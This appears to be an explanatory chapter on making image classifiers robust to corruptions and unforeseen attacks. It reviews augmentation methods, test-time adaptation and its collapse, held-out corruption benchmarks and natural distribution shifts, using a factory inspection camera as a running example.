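Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, make new training pictures out of simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or posterising it (rounding its colours to a few values). Their method treats each picture as follows:

1. Apply between one and three random operations in a row, each at a random strength. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
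2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Average this mixture with the original, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second mixed picture.
5. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar predictions for the original and both mixtures.

A long chain of operations soon produces pictures unlike anything real, so the method averages several short chains, which give variety without straying so far. For the part with a scratch 40 grey levels darker than the metal, suppose that one chain shifts the picture, another rotates it and the third leaves the scratch roughly as it was. If the chains have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original picture has a weight of 0.4 in the final mix, the scratch keeps a contrast of about 21 levels, and two ghost scratches appear with contrasts of about 12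 and 7.

For the last step, let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the predicted probabilities for the three pictures and $M$ their average. The loss is

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the network gives "defective" a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three pictures, the averaged KL term is about 0.19. If the last value is 0.8 instead, it is only about 0.009.

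Each part of the method lowers the error rate. On small corrupted photographs in ten categories, a network with ordinary training had a 26.9% error rate. Random chains alone cut this to 17.0%, chains with mixing to 13.1%, and the full method to 11.2%. *AugMix* also reports that the method lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%. *AugMax* (2021) improves robustness further by composing the random operations adversarially.

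Training on mixtures implicitly assumes that each one keeps the original picture's correct answer. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that the content is "approximately preserved", and they show that swapping colours can turn a picture of one bird into a picture of another species. Ghost copies could cause a similar problem on the factory line. If an extra hole made a part defective, a ghost hole in a picture of a good part would look like a defect, and the consistency penalty would teach the network to ignore such holes.

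The researchers left out changes in brightness and contrast, as well as noise and blur, because ImageNet-C's rules forbid training on its corruptions. Those rules don't apply to a product. The belt camera's engineers know that the lamp will dim, so they should add dimming to the operations.

### Disturbing an image-to-image network

DeepAugment creates varied training images using neural networks that take in a picture and return a picture. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) used one network built to increase resolution and another built to compress images. Each normally returns something close to its input. The researchers deliberately damaged the networks, for example by setting some weights to zero, reversing the sign of others or switching off some of the signals between layers. The output is then usually a recognisable but oddly distorted version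 of the picture. They made one distorted copy of ImageNet with each network and trained a classifier on both copies and the originals.

DeepAugment's distortions were not carefully chosen, and even its original networks were unnecessary. A variant, Noise2Net, passes the image through a small network with random weights and adds a fraction of the output to the original. On artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, such as cartoons and embroidery, training with Noise2Net gave an error rate of 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for standard DeepAugment and 63.9% for ordinary training.

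The table shows corruption errors for a ResNet-50 as percentages of AlexNet's. The ordinary network is the one that scored 76.7% earlier, a stronger baseline than the one in the AugMix experiments.

| Training | Mean (mCE) | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 80 | 80 | 66 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 67 | 64 | 65 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49 | 76 | 58 |
| Both | 53.6 | 46 | 61 | 54 |

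DeepAugment helped most with noise and hardly at all with zoom blur, while AugMix helped much more with zoom blur but hardly at all with fog. This is plausibly because AugMix creates shifted ghost copies, which look a bit like zoom blur, and nothing that looks like fog. Each method therefore seems to implicitly cover a limited range of corruptions, and combining them widens that range.

Like AugMix, DeepAugment assumes that distorting a picture preserves its content, and nobody checks each result. A damaged compression network could easily smooth away a scratch 2 pixels wide, and the picture would still be labelled "defective". That would cause the same problem as training on 40-pixel blur.

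Neither method helped much with differences unrelated to image quality. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs. With ordinary training, the error rate was 27.2% on new pictures from the same region and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the French error rate only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Distorting the training pictures does not reproduce the ways French shopfronts differ from North American ones.

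### Learning from the web's bad photographs

A developer can collect enough pictures to include many distortions naturally, instead of inventing them. People post photographs that are dark, blurred, heavily compressed or taken through a dirty window, and the captions usually still fit. A network trained on these photographs and captions has to recognise a dog in bad pictures as well as good ones.

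Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101, a larger network than the ResNet-50, that had first learned to predict hashtags on about a billion Instagram images (3.5 billion, according to Schneider and colleagues). Its mCE was 51.7%, against 66.7% for the same design trained only on ImageNet. Using AugMix and DeepAugment together, without the Instagram images, lowered that design's mCE to 44.5%, so on this benchmark well-chosen distortions helped more than training on over a thousand times as much labelled data.

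Developers who rely on web data assume that the corruption appears there often enough, and with the kind of object that matters. Instagram has many photos of blurred dogs but few of steel parts seen through steam. Developers also can't easily find out what the data contain. Instagram pre-training cut the error rate on artistic renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram is full of drawings and cartoons. Hendrycks and colleagues say that, without examining the training images, they can't tell whether the renditions were new to the network. The same doubt applies to corruptions, so it takes carefully chosen tests to show whether web-trained models generalise.

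Wang and colleagues compared many widely used image networks and found that robustness to corruptions doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training set. Large models gained little robustness from the extra computation.

### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model once a corruption appears instead of preparing it in advance. It needs only the incoming images, not their labels.

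Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, adjust batch normalisation, which many image networks already use. Batch normalisation rescales each internal measurement, or feature, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers normally come from the training data. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.2 under a dim lamp. A value of 7.2 is one standard deviation above the mean under the lamp, but the training statistics rescale it to $-1.4$, so later layers treat a high value as a low one. If the mean and standard deviation are recalculated from recent pictures, the same value becomes $+1$.

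A handful of pictures gives unreliable estimates, so the method can blend old and new. With $n$ new pictures, the mean it uses is

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The developer chooses $N$, which acts as the number of pictures that the training data count for. With $N=16$, eight new pictures get a third of the weight.

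Without retraining, this reduced a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%, about as much as DeepAugment did. Eight images were enough to reach 65.0%, and a single image gave 71.4%. The method also added to the gains from better training, reducing mCE from 53.6% to 45.4% for a network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment.

The hidden assumption here is that the recent pictures share the same shift, so that their statistics describe it. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed different corruptions and severities, the error rate barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.9%. The belt camera is close to the ideal case, because dust on the lens affects every picture until somebody cleans it. Schneider and colleagues also give the example of a car driving through a sandstorm. A row of short tunnels would suit the method less well.

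The method also assumes that the features still carry the information and are only wrongly scaled. It helps less when the network has already been trained on many poor-quality images. Adaptation changed mCE by only 0.1 points for the Instagram-trained ResNeXt and worsened it by 1.6 points for a larger version.

### When adaptation fails

Recalculated statistics can go wrong even when the corruption is steady. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one category arrives in a long run, the statistics reflect that category and not the shift. Suppose a bad delivery of steel produces 32 scratched parts in a row. A feature that detects dark lines is high for all of them, but normalisation sets its average back to zero, so the scratches look ordinary to the model.

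Many newer methods change the network's weights during use. They have no correct answers to learn from, so they usually train the network to be more confident in its own predictions. If the network classifies a part as probably good, an update raises its confidence in that label, whether or not the label is right. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three common conditions under which these methods can fail to help or do harm: mixed corruptions, small batches and an uneven mix of categories. In the worst case, the network gives every picture the same label.

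Long use makes collapse more likely because errors build up. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested this in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, using long streams of ImageNet pictures in which one corruption gradually replaces another. The table shows accuracy for a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the ResNet. REM and ROID are existing adaptation methods.

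| Method | Easy stream | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| REM | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| ROID, resets at fixed intervals | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| ROID, resets when collapse threatens | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

REM gained 11 points on the easy stream and lost almost 4 on the hard one. A developer who tested it only in mild conditions would have expected an improvement everywhere.

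The simplest remedy is to restore the original weights at regular intervals, but this also discards whatever useful things the network has learned. Lim and colleagues instead track how concentrated the predictions are on a few categories. When the concentration rises above its running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, resetting more layers for larger rises. They set their method's parameters on a small part of one hard stream, so its lead on the hard streams may be slightly overstated. Still, a fixed schedule clearly works less well when corruptions vary in length. For a ResNet-50 on one hard stream, regular resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% when every corruption lasted equally long, but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% when the durations varied at random.

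Small batches are a problem for only some methods. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) recommends batches of at least 16 to 32 pictures, though its method still performs reasonably with 4. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) works equally well with one picture at a time, but its gain on artistic renditions is modest, from 41.8% to 43.5%.

Hwang and colleagues also designed a method for single pictures. Before deployment, it uses the network's final layer, which never changes, to calculate an ideal point for the features of each category. During use, it adjusts the network immediately for a new picture only if the picture's features are already close to the ideal point for the predicted category. It also stores one picture per category and regularly adjusts the network to move the features of these pictures towards their ideal points. To detect collapse, it regularly reclassifies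 the stored pictures and restores the original weights if more than a quarter of them end up in the same category.

On the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at full severity, the new method averaged 49.6% accuracy with a fresh start before each corruption, and the best older method, ReCAP, reached 46.9%. When the networks had to continue from one corruption to the next, the new method fell to 40.8% and ReCAP to 13.9%. Every older method tested on this network collapsed or lost much of its accuracy somewhere in the sequence.

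The new method assumes that a corruption moves the features but leaves the final layer's boundaries between categories valid. It would also need changes for the belt, because with only two categories a healthy network puts half of the remembered pictures in each, which is already above the limit of a quarter.

### Facing a stronger attack than the one in training

The assumption that new changes resemble old ones can be made precise for attackers. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a defender who trains against one set of changes and then faces a larger set. Let $S(x)$ contain the altered versions of picture $x$ that the defender trains against, and let $T(x)$ contain everything the attacker can really do, including all of $S(x)$. Split the model $f$ into a part $h$ that extracts features and a final classifier that turns the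 features into a prediction. The variation of $h$ is the largest distance between the features of two altered versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\Big]$$

Their bound says that the extra worst-case loss from facing $T$ instead of $S$ is limited:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes. The most damaging picture in $S(x)$ and the most damaging one in $T(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so their features can't be further apart than the largest distance within $T(x)$. If $\sigma$ and $\rho$ are both 1 and the variation is 0.3, the larger attack adds at most 0.3 to the average loss. The argument doesn't require an attacker, so it also covers fog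 if $T(x)$ contains the foggy pictures.

The defender doesn't know $T$ and can measure only $V(h,S)$. Dai and colleagues therefore require an "expansion function", which bounds the variation under $T$ in terms of the variation under $S$. The bound has to hold for every feature extractor the defender might end up with, and it has to shrink to zero as the variation under $S$ does.

Such a rule doesn't always exist. If the defender trains only on clean pictures, $S(x)$ contains a single picture and its variation is zero for every network, however badly the network reacts to other changes. There is also no rule if $S$ contains only changes in brightness and $T$ also contains blur, because a network can ignore brightness completely and still be very sensitive to blur. Dai and colleagues prove that the rule does exist for simple linear feature extractors and limits on pixel changes, under a mild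 condition on the extractor.

Where it exists, the defender can prepare for an unknown attack by reducing the variation under the known one. Their regularisation term does this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss for each picture:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert$$

Ordinary training against attacks involves searching for one damaging version of each picture. The added term involves searching for two versions whose features are as far apart as possible, then training the network to bring those features closer together.

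On small photographs in ten categories, a ResNet-18 trained against slight changes to every pixel resisted a wider set of attacks on only 2.5% of pictures. The wider set included stronger pixel changes, small spatial distortions and recolouring. Adding the term raised the figure to 12.6%, which still left most pictures open to attack. Resistance to the original attack stayed about the same.

Dai and colleagues admit that the bound can be very loose and that nobody knows whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general. They measured the variation of 315 saved networks for each known attack, and in every comparison a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation under the larger attack. This is encouraging for similar kinds of pixel change, but it is weak evidence about unrelated ones.

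Later work from the same group questions whether the defence should stay fixed. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) objects that the usual goal of robustness gives no guidance on what to do after an attack succeeds. It proposes continual adaptive robustness, in which developers quickly update a deployed model whenever someone discovers a new attack, without losing protection against the old ones. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) presents the first defence built for this purpose, which adds a regularisation term to both the initial training and the later updates.

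This differs from test-time adaptation because people identify the new attack before the model changes. Developers can then add the attack to their list of threats, simulate it and test against it. General robustness only has to limit the damage until the update is ready. The factory's engineers could do the same when steam first appears above the belt. They could add steam to the threat model, collect pictures of it and retrain the network, while checking that the network still works despite blur and dust.

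### What the general methods cost

The changes in clean accuracy below are for the networks already described. The figure for the variation penalty is the change relative to the same defence without it.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.4 points higher | Three predictions per training picture instead of one |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 0.3 points lower | As above, plus two distorted copies of the training set |
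| Instagram pre-training | 2.9 points higher | Training on about a billion more pictures |
| New batch statistics | Almost unchanged with large batches | Very little, and none in training |
| Variation penalty | 9.9 points lower | A second search for damaging changes during training |

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the task. On the North American shopfronts, DeepAugment lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points. A developer should measure the loss on the product's own pictures, particularly if the important details are small.

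These methods also differ in predictability, which is harder to show in a table. AugMix, DeepAugment and web data all produce a fixed network, which gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Engineers can test the exact network they will install, though they can't predict how it will handle an unnamed corruption. If the network instead recomputes its batch statistics in use, its answer for one part can depend on which other parts passed under the camera around the same time.

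The behaviour of a network that updates its own weights depends on everything it has seen since its last reset. Hwang and colleagues ran several methods on simulated fog 100 times each, with the pictures in a different order each time. Three recent methods fell below 5% accuracy in 66%, 33% and 62% of the runs, while their own never did. ReCAP, the second of these three, had an average accuracy of 39%. Its successful runs must have averaged between 56% and 59%, so 39% is not typical of either its successful or its failed runs.

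A test or certificate obtained before installation no longer covers such a network after its first update. If the belt's engineers want to use such a network, they could run an unadapted copy beside it and have an inspector check any part for which the two give different results.

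## Testing robustness to corruptions left out of training

The belt camera's engineers can estimate how their network will handle unforeseen problems, such as the film of oil on the lens, by holding some corruptions out of training and testing the finished network on them. The result is informative only if the held-out corruptions are really new to the network. This is hard to ensure with a public test, because developers can train on its corruptions, train on similar-looking ones, or keep whichever of their methods scores best on it.

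### Splitting corruptions as well as pictures

Developers normally divide their pictures into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing between versions of it, and a test set that they use once, at the end. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that corruptions need the same division. They treat robustness as a second learning problem on top of recognising objects, in which the alterations used in training are the training examples and the benchmark's corruptions are the test examples. These datasets are very small, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations.

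With so few examples, a method can score well by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 methods, each of which would score 70% if averaged over every corruption the camera could encounter. On any particular set of 15 corruptions, the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will then score about 75.6% on average, and the team will report an improvement of more than 5 points that doesn't exist. If the team instead picks the winner on validation corruptions and then measures it once on different ones, its expected score on those is 70%.

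The validation and test corruptions must also be unlike each other. An oil film blurs a picture much as poor focus does, so the belt's engineers should put both in the same set. If they tuned the network on poor focus and then tested it on oil, they would learn little about how it handles glare or a faulty cable.

ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. Speckle noise, for example, is closely related to shot noise. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) still uses this split, tuning the competing methods on the four extra corruptions and testing them on the other 15. This is much better than tuning on the test itself, but a setting that suits speckle noise will probably suit shot noise too.

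### Measuring how alike two changes are

A small experiment by Mintun and colleagues shows why it isn't enough to leave the exact test corruption out of training. They trained several networks on small photographs, each with one type of simple alteration, and tested them all under motion blur, which none had seen in training. Networks trained on geometric alterations, such as sideways shifts, still did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better. Like AugMix, the training method overlaid altered copies of each picture, so the shifts produced something like blur.

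To measure this kind of similarity, Mintun and colleagues took an ordinary network and recorded its features, the list of numbers it calculates just before choosing a category. If $\hat f(x)$ stands for the features of picture $x$, they describe an alteration $t$ by the average change it causes in them:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The same 100 pictures were used for every corruption. Two corruptions that move the features in the same direction by the same amount get nearly the same description, even if they change different pixels.

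An augmentation method produces many different alterations, so it corresponds to a cloud of points and not a single one. The obvious measure is the distance from the centre of the cloud to the corruption, but it predicts errors badly. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained impulse noise, although the centre of the cloud had moved steadily away. Since a few similar examples are enough, they use the distance to the nearest point, which they call the minimal sample distance:

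$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

Here $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the augmentation method, and $p_c$ is the distribution of corrupting changes, such as motion blurs in different directions.

Suppose there are only two features, and motion blur changes them by $(6,0)$ on average. An augmentation method produces three alterations, which change the features by $(0,5)$, $(-4,1)$ and $(5,1)$. Their distances from the blur are 7.8, 10.0 and 1.4, so the minimal sample distance is 1.4. The centre of the three points is 6.1 away, which would wrongly suggest that the method produces nothing similar to blur.

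Mintun and colleagues then checked whether a smaller distance goes with a lower error. They took nine simple operations, five geometric and four that change colours. Including or leaving out each one gives $2^9=512$ augmentation schemes. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between distance and error across the schemes was above 0.6. Adding sideways shifts to a scheme brought it closer to motion blur, and adding "solarize", which creates bright pixels, brought it closer to impulse noise.

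The measure predicted errors poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies between ordinary pictures. It also failed to predict how well AutoAugment, a method that searches for useful combinations of image operations, would perform on fog. A large distance therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that a test corruption is new to the network.

### Ten corruptions unlike ImageNet-C

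If robustness depends on similarity to the training alterations, a method that does well on ImageNet-C could do badly on other corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the severities so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. They also fixed the selection procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed, so they couldn't pick corruptions on which a particular method did badly.

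The table shows a ResNet-50's error rates as plain percentages of wrong answers, not the mCE values given earlier. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new set | Share of the improvement that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
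| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by almost 6 points on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 0.9 points on the new set. A developer who chose between them by their ImageNet-C scores would have picked the worse method for the new corruptions. AugMix is practically tied with Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C but is more than 4 points better on the new set.

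The likely reason is that Patch Gaussian trains on noise, and ImageNet-C contains a lot of noise. Patch Gaussian was also measured to be close to frosted-glass blur, which looks more like noise than its name suggests because it shuffles neighbouring pixels. Developers would therefore have had to exclude from training both noise and anything else that resembles the test corruptions, and they may not recognise the resemblance without measuring it.

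The error rates of five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent change between the old set and the new one, so the new set isn't simply harder. The changes ranged from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.1 points, the latter for a network pre-trained on Instagram pictures (38.1% on the old set, 39.2% on the new).

The reversal between Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment depends on two of the ten new corruptions. Every method did much better than ordinary training on "blue noise sample", which resembles impulse noise even though the measure placed it far away. AutoAugment also did well on a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, perhaps because its shifts and rotations also leave parts of the picture empty. Without these two corruptions, the errors are 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.4% for ordinary training, so neither method helps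 noticeably and the ranking between them is meaningless.

AugMix and DeepAugment are more robust. On the same eight corruptions, AugMix has an error of 54.3%, and combining the two methods brings it to about 50%. The combination lowers the error by 31 points for single-frequency noise but by only about 2 points for "inverse sparkles". Mintun and colleagues think that broad methods generalise better because a more varied set of alterations is more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption.

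Later researchers have partly adopted this kind of testing. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses three sets of corruptions only for testing: ImageNet-C, Mintun and colleagues' ten corruptions, and 12 others that imitate effects in three-dimensional scenes. Zhang and colleagues added six sensor and transmission faults that ImageNet-C lacks, such as dead pixels. They set the severities before testing any model, so the results could not influence the difficulty.

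### When the web already contains the test

Leaving a corruption out of the augmentations doesn't keep it out of training if the training pictures already contain it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with corruptions similar to those in all four ImageNet-C families, including noisy, blurred and heavily compressed ones. Training on such a collection probably exposes a network to most of what ImageNet-C tests.

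This strengthens the earlier doubt about web-trained networks, whose good ImageNet-C scores may only measure familiarity with the corruptions. But it doesn't make the network any worse. If a product has to work in fog, it doesn't matter whether the network learned about fog from a simulation or from photographs.

Many models have also begun to score so well on ImageNet-C that the test hardly separates them. Li, Klein and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off across modern models on a version of the test with 16 broad categories. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, covers 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across its models.

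Saturation is far from complete, though, since the CLIP-based classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested still failed under strong Gaussian noise. Results at the strongest levels are also hard to interpret because some of the pictures no longer show the object. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 for this reason. The highest useful score can therefore be well below 100%.

To get a test that was new even to web-trained networks, Li, Klein and colleagues invented six distortions too artificial to be common online:

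- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small picture of a similar colour.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short, slightly bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts horizontal pieces of the picture and separates its colours.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers the picture with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
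- **Stickers** covers it with patches cut from other pictures.

Each distortion has five strengths. The researchers applied every distortion at every strength to 273 pictures in each of 16 categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs, which gives over 130,000 test pictures. They then tested 58 vision models. As a further check on novelty, they used a standard measure of the difference between two image collections to compare the new set and ImageNet-C with the web images. The distance was about 70 for the new set and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

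Leaving distortions out of training doesn't guarantee that they are completely new to a network. Some of the best networks learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that this helped those networks handle the Stickers and Geometric Shapes distortions. If so, the training task resembled part of the test.

### What it is worth to know the distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues also trained one large network on the six distortions to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise the objects. The experiment also gives an estimate of how much it helps to name the corruptions in advance. The network had already learned from about two billion web images and from ImageNet before the researchers trained it further on about 336,000 distorted pictures that were not in the test.

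The last two columns of the table show results for people and for models without this extra training. Each number is the best result for that distortion, averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After | Best person | Best model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
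| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

On average, accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. The gains were largest for Stickers and Vertical Lines, at more than 42 points each. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. Accuracy on undistorted pictures fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

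This supports naming any corruption that a developer can foresee. Even a network with an enormous and varied training set gained far more from training on the right distortion than developers usually gain from a better general method. However, the 30-point average is probably close to the most that such knowledge can add. The researchers made their training images with the same software that produced the test pictures, whereas the belt's engineers would have only an imperfect simulation of an oil film. The researchers also picked distortions that would be unfamiliar to web-trained networks. For Luminance Checkerboard, which the network already handled well, the gain was less than 10 points, and another network did slightly better without any special training.

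### Models against people

Nineteen students viewed each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The best models match or beat the best people. EVA-G, the strongest model, averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. An older ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. In the 2018 comparison, by contrast, networks often failed on distortions they hadn't trained on.

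The margin varies a lot between distortions. The best person was slightly ahead of the best model on Mosaic and almost level with it on Glitched pictures, and people beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. The models were far ahead where objects were covered or the lighting was uneven. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so roughly six people worked on each one. The 55.2% therefore combines different people's best results and is probably higher than one person would score on all six.

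The models also make different mistakes from people. Their agreement with people on which pictures are hard stayed below 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At the strongest level, Stickers hide about 92% of the object, and some models still name it correctly. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that these models use what remains of the background. A network that recognises a boat from a strip of water might do well on this test and then fail on a boat in a shed. The background of a scratch on a steel part contains no such clue.

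The two general-purpose chatbots in the comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, close to the best people's average. Both date from 2024, so newer models would probably do better. Unfamiliar pictures can also be difficult for reasons other than distortion. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 86.7% on familiar data and 58.9% on a hard set of unfamiliar data.

Models that do well on ImageNet-C generally also do well on the new distortions. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the two tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. ImageNet-C can still help to shortlist models, but is a poor way to choose between two close candidates.

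### Attacks left out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar test for attacks, called ImageNet-UA. The defender may know the usual limits on pixel changes but not the attacks in the test. The six test attacks include artificial fog, snow and JPEG damage. In ImageNet-UA, the attacker adjusts the details of the fog until the network fails, whereas the fog in ImageNet-C is random.

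Like MultiRobustBench, the benchmark scores a model on each attack relative to a network trained against that attack. Kang and colleagues found that training against a stronger version of one attack can reduce robustness to others. When they quadrupled the size of the pixel changes in training, the score against such changes rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the mean score on the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

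Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks, 18 of them new, in a later version of the same paper. Eight attacks form the test, and the other 11 are available for tuning defences, so the benchmark now has the separate validation set that Mintun and colleagues recommend for corruptions. The main score is the mean accuracy under the eight test attacks.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under the eight attacks |
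|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, small changes to every pixel | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, changes limited by straight-line distance | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| DINOv2, pre-trained on a large image collection | 86.1% | 27.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix did best of the augmentation methods on both sets of random corruptions, but they barely help against Kaufmann and colleagues' optimised attacks. A held-out test therefore needs to match the kind of robustness being claimed as well as the kind of corruption. Kaufmann and colleagues found that performance on ImageNet-C correlates with performance under random versions of their attacks, while performance under the optimised versions more closely resembles resistance to ordinary pixel attacks. A developer worried about weather should give more weight to the random versions.

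Some combinations of defences generalise better. On small photographs, training against pixel changes alone gave 37.3% accuracy under the held-out attacks and an augmentation method called PixMix alone gave 15.0%, while using both gave 45.1%. Combining the variation penalty described earlier with another defence raised accuracy from 26.2% to 29.5% on a 100-category version of the test.

The chosen strength of an attack can matter as much as the chosen type. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the allowed size of pixel changes, which a leading benchmark fixes at a single value. On small photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking for one type of change. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places for another type. They recommend comparing whole curves of accuracy against strength. The noisy digits described earlier show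 that tests of corruptions need such curves too.

### From artificial corruptions to real photographs

All of these tests use artificial changes, while a deployed camera takes real photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested how well robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 artificial corruptions and seven natural shifts, which used unmodified pictures.

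A more accurate model usually does better everywhere, so they first removed the effect of clean accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be model $f$'s accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted pictures. If $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy usually reach, then the effective robustness of $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

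Suppose model A's accuracy drops from 80% on the original pictures to 75% on the shifted ones, and model B's drops from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with A's original accuracy usually get 68% on the shifted pictures, and those with B's usually get 79%, then A's effective robustness is +7 points and B's is −3. B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but only because it was much more accurate on the original ones.

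By this measure, robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with robustness to ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. For pixel attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on larger and more varied data helped most on natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 times as much data had no effective robustness.

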